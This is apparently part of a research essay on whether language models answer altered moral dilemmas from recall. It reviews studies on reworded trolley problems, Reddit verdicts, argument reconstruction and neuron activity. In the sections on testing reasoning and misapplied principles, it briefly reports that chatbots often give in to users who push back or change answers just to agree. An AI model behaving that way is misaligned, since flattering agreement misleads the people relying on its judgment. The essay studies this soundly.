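| Reworded moral questions (Schröder and colleagues, 2025) | A few words, and so the meaning | Most of the wording | Four, mostly from 2024 or earlier | Rating that barely moved |
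| Trolley problem named or described (Himmelreich, 2026) | The wording only | The facts | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o3 | Mostly refusals and evasions, some changed verdicts |
| New moral scenarios (Kilov and colleagues, 2025) | The whole story | The tasks | Six, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Missed facts |
| St. Petersburg game (Huang and colleagues, 2026) | A limit of 20 tosses | Coin, prizes, question | 28, some as recent as April 2026 | Incoherent pair of prices |
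| Pascal's mugging with good odds | The odds and the promise | Stranger, alley, magic powers | No controlled test found | Unknown |

If a model answers an altered case from recall, its mistake should be an answer that would have been right before the change. Models made mistakes like this on the transfusion case, the riddles and the reworded questions. On the trolley prompts they mostly gave evasive answers instead, and in the St. Petersburg study nearly all the models took the limit into account.

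Even a mistake that recall would predict is weak evidence of recall if the model would have made it without knowing the original case. If a model advises doctors to override consenting parents in 40% of runs, but also gives bad advice in 40% of runs on equally simple cases that nobody has written about, the famous story has not made bad advice more likely. Recall would be a better explanation if the mistake became rarer in an unfamiliar story with the same facts, or if models that knew the original better made it more often. Fascendini and colleagues found a link between mistakes and memorisation for riddles, but for the moral dilemmas the evidence so far is mostly the mistakes themselves.

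### Misreading and charitable correction

A model that gets an altered case wrong may have overlooked the altered fact, or noticed it and assumed that the user made a mistake. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the two prisoner campaigns are evidence against the second explanation, at least for that model.

To test other models, a researcher could add to the trolley prompt that the five people died the day before and that an undertaker had been taking their bodies to a cemetery. A model that still recommended pulling the lever to save them would be very unlikely to have read their deaths as a typing error.

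Simple oversight is harder to rule out. A researcher could ask the model in a separate run whether the parents agreed to the transfusion. If it answers that they did, but still advises the doctors to override them, it can read the fact and has failed to use it. If it answers that they refused, recall might still be responsible, because training on cases where parents refuse may lead the model to misread the sentence that reports consent.

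A matched but unfamiliar story would help show why a model wrongly says that the parents refused. For example, a vet wants to operate on a farmer's calf, and the farmer agrees. A model that reads carelessly should sometimes say that the farmer refused too. If it makes this mistake only with the parents, the familiar story is probably misleading it.

### Trained refusal

Developers train chatbots to be careful about some subjects, and this caution can affect the results of a moral test even if the model has not memorised the case. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) repeated an earlier study in which models chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. About a fifth of the responses from LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, did not clearly choose either option. Some said that the model could not choose because both options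 involved people's deaths. Oh and Demberg consider this a good response in principle, but they left such responses out of their calculations because they reveal no preference.

Other models also avoid giving a verdict when the prompt doesn't require one. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. When told to choose a verdict, the models blamed only the writer in 38.2% of cases. Without any instructions, they did so in 9.2%, and 21.0% of their responses gave no verdict. They tended to offer support and practical advice instead.

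A model's caution is harder to recognise when it leads to a verdict than when it leads to a refusal to judge. For example, a model that has learned to distrust strangers who ask for money will tell Maria to keep her $5, which is also the textbook answer.

Such caution should depend on the subject and on whether the user seems to want advice, and it should affect unknown stories as much as famous ones. A researcher could test for it by telling the model that Maria paid the audited stranger last week and asking whether her choice was reasonable. If the model approves, but advises her not to pay when asked beforehand, reluctance to give risky advice is the more likely explanation, because a model that recalls the puzzle should disapprove of paying both times.

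### Answers that change with many rewordings

A model may also be so unstable that a changed answer is weak evidence that the particular change mattered. The study of Reddit posts is useful here because all 2,939 posts date from January to March 2025, a period van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose to make it less likely that the models had seen them in training. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, and counted how often a model's verdict differed from its usual one after various changes. The models could give five verdicts: the writer is at fault, the other person is, both are, neither is, or the post doesn't give enough information.

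| Change to the prompt | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (the same prompt again) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as a different time of day or an extra sentence | 7.5% |
| A new point of view, such as telling the story in the third person | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system prompt, which sets up the conversation | 22.5% |
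| Removing the instructions | 55.0% |

The last three figures come from a sample of 100 posts. The 55.0% figure is also less reliable than the others because another model had to infer verdicts from free-form advice. Two people who sorted a sample of these responses agreed only 66.1% of the time.

Small edits made no more difference than asking the same question twice. Kilov and colleagues similarly found in 2026 that irrelevant details hardly affected which moral considerations newer models listed. But changes to the point of view and the layout of the prompt altered more than a fifth of verdicts, on posts whose answers the models had probably not memorised. So recall is only one possible explanation for why o3 rejects the push in Footbridge under one wording and often accepts it under another.

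Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts across the different layouts. They also disagreed more on posts where they checked and reconsidered their conclusions, probably because those posts were harder.

The effect of point of view may partly reflect recall. Rewriting the posts changed the narrator's perspective, but it also removed the forum's own language, including its standard question and labels. A model that had learned how people on that forum usually judge each other might stop imitating them without those cues. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest instead that the narrator's perspective affects what a model infers about the social situation, but their test doesn't separate the two explanations.

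Oh and Demberg found a much cruder instability in LLaMA2-7B-chat. They reproduced the earlier study's results almost exactly, including preferences for sparing larger groups and physically fit people. When they changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly every preference reversed, because the model now almost always chose (B) or gave no usable answer. When they kept the original labels but put "Case 2" first, the model strongly preferred "Case 1", whatever that option contained.

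A preference for a label can look like a moral preference if the options are unevenly distributed across the labels. Suppose the option that spares the young is labelled "Case 1" in 60% of prompts. A model that always answers "Case 1" will spare the young 60% of the time, even though age has no effect on its answer. Oh and Demberg found such uneven distributions in the earlier study. After they balanced the options, some of the apparent preferences disappeared.

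A test of Pascal's mugging should therefore swap the options' labels as well as their order. Applying every rewording to an unfamiliar case would also help, because general instability should affect answers to both the familiar and unfamiliar cases.

Errors that lean towards the textbook answer don't by themselves show that a model is relying on recall, because an irrelevant change to the prompt can also push an unstable model's answers mostly in one direction. When a different layout of the Reddit prompts changed whether a model blamed the writer, the model switched to clearing the writer about four times as often as it switched to blaming them.

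General instability is a poor explanation for errors on cases with no moral conflict. Changes to the text of Reddit posts altered 50.6% of verdicts when a model had originally found everyone at fault, but 8.9% when it had blamed only the other person. Oh and Demberg likewise report high accuracy across different wordings when the choice involved no dilemma. Giving blood to a child whose parents consent involves no dilemma either, so even an unstable model should usually get it right. If a model repeatedly overrides the parents, recall is a better explanation than instability, though careless reading could produce the same error.

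### The form of the answer

A model may also lose marks because of the required answer format, even if it could give the right answer in another format. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models part of an argument from an encyclopedia of philosophy and asked for the missing conclusion or premises. The models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and superfluous answers.

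The researchers first wondered whether the models were refusing to discuss views their training discourages. They read Claude Opus 4.5's written reasoning and found that the model kept to the task. It lost marks for other reasons, such as listing several conclusions when the marking scheme had only one, or splitting a conclusion into two correct halves that the automatic marker rejected.

Kierans and colleagues then told a newer set of models how many premises to list. On those questions, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 0.510 to 0.662 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.488 to 0.665. When asked for a single conclusion, GPT-5.1 improved to 0.667, but Gemini fell to 0.200. Testing Gemini only in that format would have suggested that it was very poor at following moral arguments.

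These scores are rough. The automatic marker agreed only moderately with a human marker, the arguments came from three articles, and no people took the test for comparison. But the scores do show that format matters, because the same model scored very differently on the same arguments when the format changed.

In another experiment, Kierans and colleagues removed the encyclopedia passage and left only the premises. Most models found the conclusion about as well as before, and some did better. Kierans and colleagues infer that the models already knew these well-known arguments, but the models could also have worked out the conclusions from the premises. In one example, the premises say that if only pleasure mattered, it would be irrational to refuse a machine that guarantees maximum pleasure, and that refusing is not irrational. A model could deduce from these that pleasure is not all that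 matters, even if it had never seen the argument before.

An altered argument would separate the two explanations. If the second premise were that refusing the experience machine *is* irrational, and any other premises that favour refusing were removed, the argument would no longer support the conclusion that something besides pleasure matters. A model that relied on recall would probably still draw that conclusion.

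Several of the tests on altered cases allowed only a yes or no, a single number, or one answer with a one-sentence explanation. Repeating each case as a yes-or-no question, a choice between labelled options and an open question would show how much the format matters. An error that appears in only one format probably doesn't come from a memorised verdict. The format probably doesn't explain the transfusion error, though, because no format requires a model to invent a refusal.

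### The facsimile problem

Haas and colleagues discuss the more general difficulty, which they call the facsimile problem, in a road-map for testing moral competence published in Nature in February 2026. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. This is broader than recall, because a model that condemns an act because words like "steal" usually come with condemnation is producing a facsimile of moral reasoning even if it recognises no particular case.

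The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the road-map, explained the proposal to his university's magazine, UAB Reporter (2026). He distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Existing tests mostly measure performance. Many come from psychology, where researchers designed them to expose human errors, and models have been trained on both the questions and the commentary on them.

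Haas and colleagues therefore want adversarial tests, designed to show that a model is *not* reasoning. The questions would be ones that models have not seen, written so that guessing the expected answer does not work. One example involves artificial insemination and, in the magazine's words, "a father becoming his own half-brother", a case that presumably has no textbook answer.

They also propose changing both morally relevant and irrelevant details within each question. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it keeps a surprise party secret, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should take the surprise party into account and ignore the day. Researchers should also vary the wording and format, because models have given one answer when choosing from a list and the opposite answer when replying briefly in their own words to the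 same question.

These tests work well for checking whether a model is competent, but failing one doesn't always mean the model was recalling an answer. A model cannot have memorised the answer to a question it has never seen, so a failure there must have another cause, such as a misleading association or poor reasoning. A model that changes its verdict when a lie moves from Monday to Tuesday is unreliable, but no remembered answer explains the change. A test for recall still needs a famous case with its facts changed.

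*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) applies the road-map differently, by questioning the steps of a model's argument. If a model argues from expert opinion, for example, a questioner might ask whether the person cited is an expert on the subject and whether other experts agree. The paper predicts that a facsimile will fail when someone challenges the specific steps of its argument.

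Challenging a model's answer over several rounds may be a good test of reasoning on unfamiliar questions. It is less promising for Pascal's mugging, because a model could defend its refusal by recalling the published objections and replies. A model that reasoned well might also give in to a persistent questioner, because chatbots often agree with users who push back.

### Activity inside a small model

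Researchers can also look at what happens inside a model when it reads a famous case. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* does this for one small model using Transluce, a tool that lists the most active neurons (units in the network) with an AI-written description of what each responds to. The prompts included 31 trolley problems, each with five lives against one. Fifteen varied how the trolley is diverted, for example by a lever, a laser sensor or a software command, and 16 kept the lever but varied who the people are.

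The researchers classed neurons as related to ethics if their descriptions contained words such as "moral" or "harm". About 5% qualified in both sets of trolley prompts, and the highest-ranked of these was typically the third most active neuron overall. Which other neurons ranked highly depended partly on the wording. One described as "Override" was prominent when a software command diverted the trolley, and one described as "junction" was prominent for the laser sensor and for a siren that disoriented the driver. Changing the mechanism altered the ranking of the eight most active neurons somewhat more than changing the people did.

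Changing the surface details of a dilemma can alter which neurons unrelated to ethics are most active. This is very weak evidence about recall, because a neuron that responds to the word "override" should become active when the word appears, however the model reaches its verdict. The paper acknowledges this as one possible explanation and does not claim that these neurons influence the answer. It would not be a fault if they did, since a model has to take the mechanism into account to work out what happens to the people.

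One neuron may be more relevant. Transluce describes it as responding to ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism and choices about saving people, and it was among the ten most active in all 31 trolley prompts. It could help the model recognise a trolley problem or represent the choice itself. But the measurements combined the prompt with the response, so the neuron might be active only because the usual answer to a trolley problem mentions utilitarianism.

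A more direct test would suppress this neuron while the model answered the version in which the five people are already dead. If the model then stopped recommending the lever, but its error rate on an unfamiliar case with the same facts did not fall, recognizing the famous problem would be a likely cause of the error. The study did not intervene on any neurons, and none of its trolley prompts described a case in which pulling the lever saves nobody.

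The model recommended acting in 19 of the 31 cases, recommended against it in one, and made no clear recommendation in 11. The researchers kept only one answer to each prompt, and it came from a different run from the neuron measurements, so they could not link a particular pattern of activity to a particular verdict. Larger models may work differently.

### Habits, sound verdicts and misapplied principles

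Even if better tests showed that a model answers famous cases from memory, that would not by itself show that it lacks moral judgment. People often answer from habit too, as in Luchins's water-jar experiment, and some habits are good. A nurse who checks a patient's name before giving blood is usually following one. Whether a verdict is sound depends on the reasons that support it, even if no one went through them again before answering.

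Models can also apply learned distinctions to new cases. MINT Lab's research overview, *Language Model Moral Competence*, describes a 2024 study by Fränken and colleagues that generated new dilemmas from a template of causes and effects. GPT-4 and Claude 2 rated harm as less permissible when it was the means of helping others than when it was a side effect, much as people did. The distinction between means and side effects is the usual explanation for the different verdicts on Switch and Footbridge. The models may well have learned it from discussions of those cases, but they applied it to stories that were not in the textbooks.

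A model might also hold a principle and apply it badly. The same overview describes a study by Nunes and colleagues that had GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rate abstract moral values and then judge concrete situations. The abstract ratings explained between 1% and 10% of the variation in the models' concrete judgments, compared with 17% to 38% for people. MINT Lab takes this as evidence that the models cannot transfer principles between contexts. The gap is large, but the human figures are also low, and they are hardly evidence that people have no values. Both models are also several generations old.

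A researcher could test whether a model misapplied a principle or lacks it by pointing out the fact it overlooked. If the model has a principle of respecting parents' consent, it should correct its advice when told that the parents agreed, and then handle similar cases better in the same conversation. Models sometimes change their answers just to agree with the user, so the researcher should also try a false correction, such as insisting that the parents refused when the text says they consented. A model that understood the case should reject the false correction.

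This defence of learned answers is more convincing for transfusions than for tiny probabilities. Doctors are usually right to override a refusal when a transfusion would save a child's life, and a model that has learned this will go wrong mainly in unusual cases. Refusing a stranger who promises astronomical rewards is also a sound habit, because nearly everyone who makes such an offer is lying or joking. But a charity may have a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a terrible pandemic with no dishonest stranger involved. To advise the charity well, a model would need a view about how much such a chance is worth, and learning to refuse the mugger may not have given it one.
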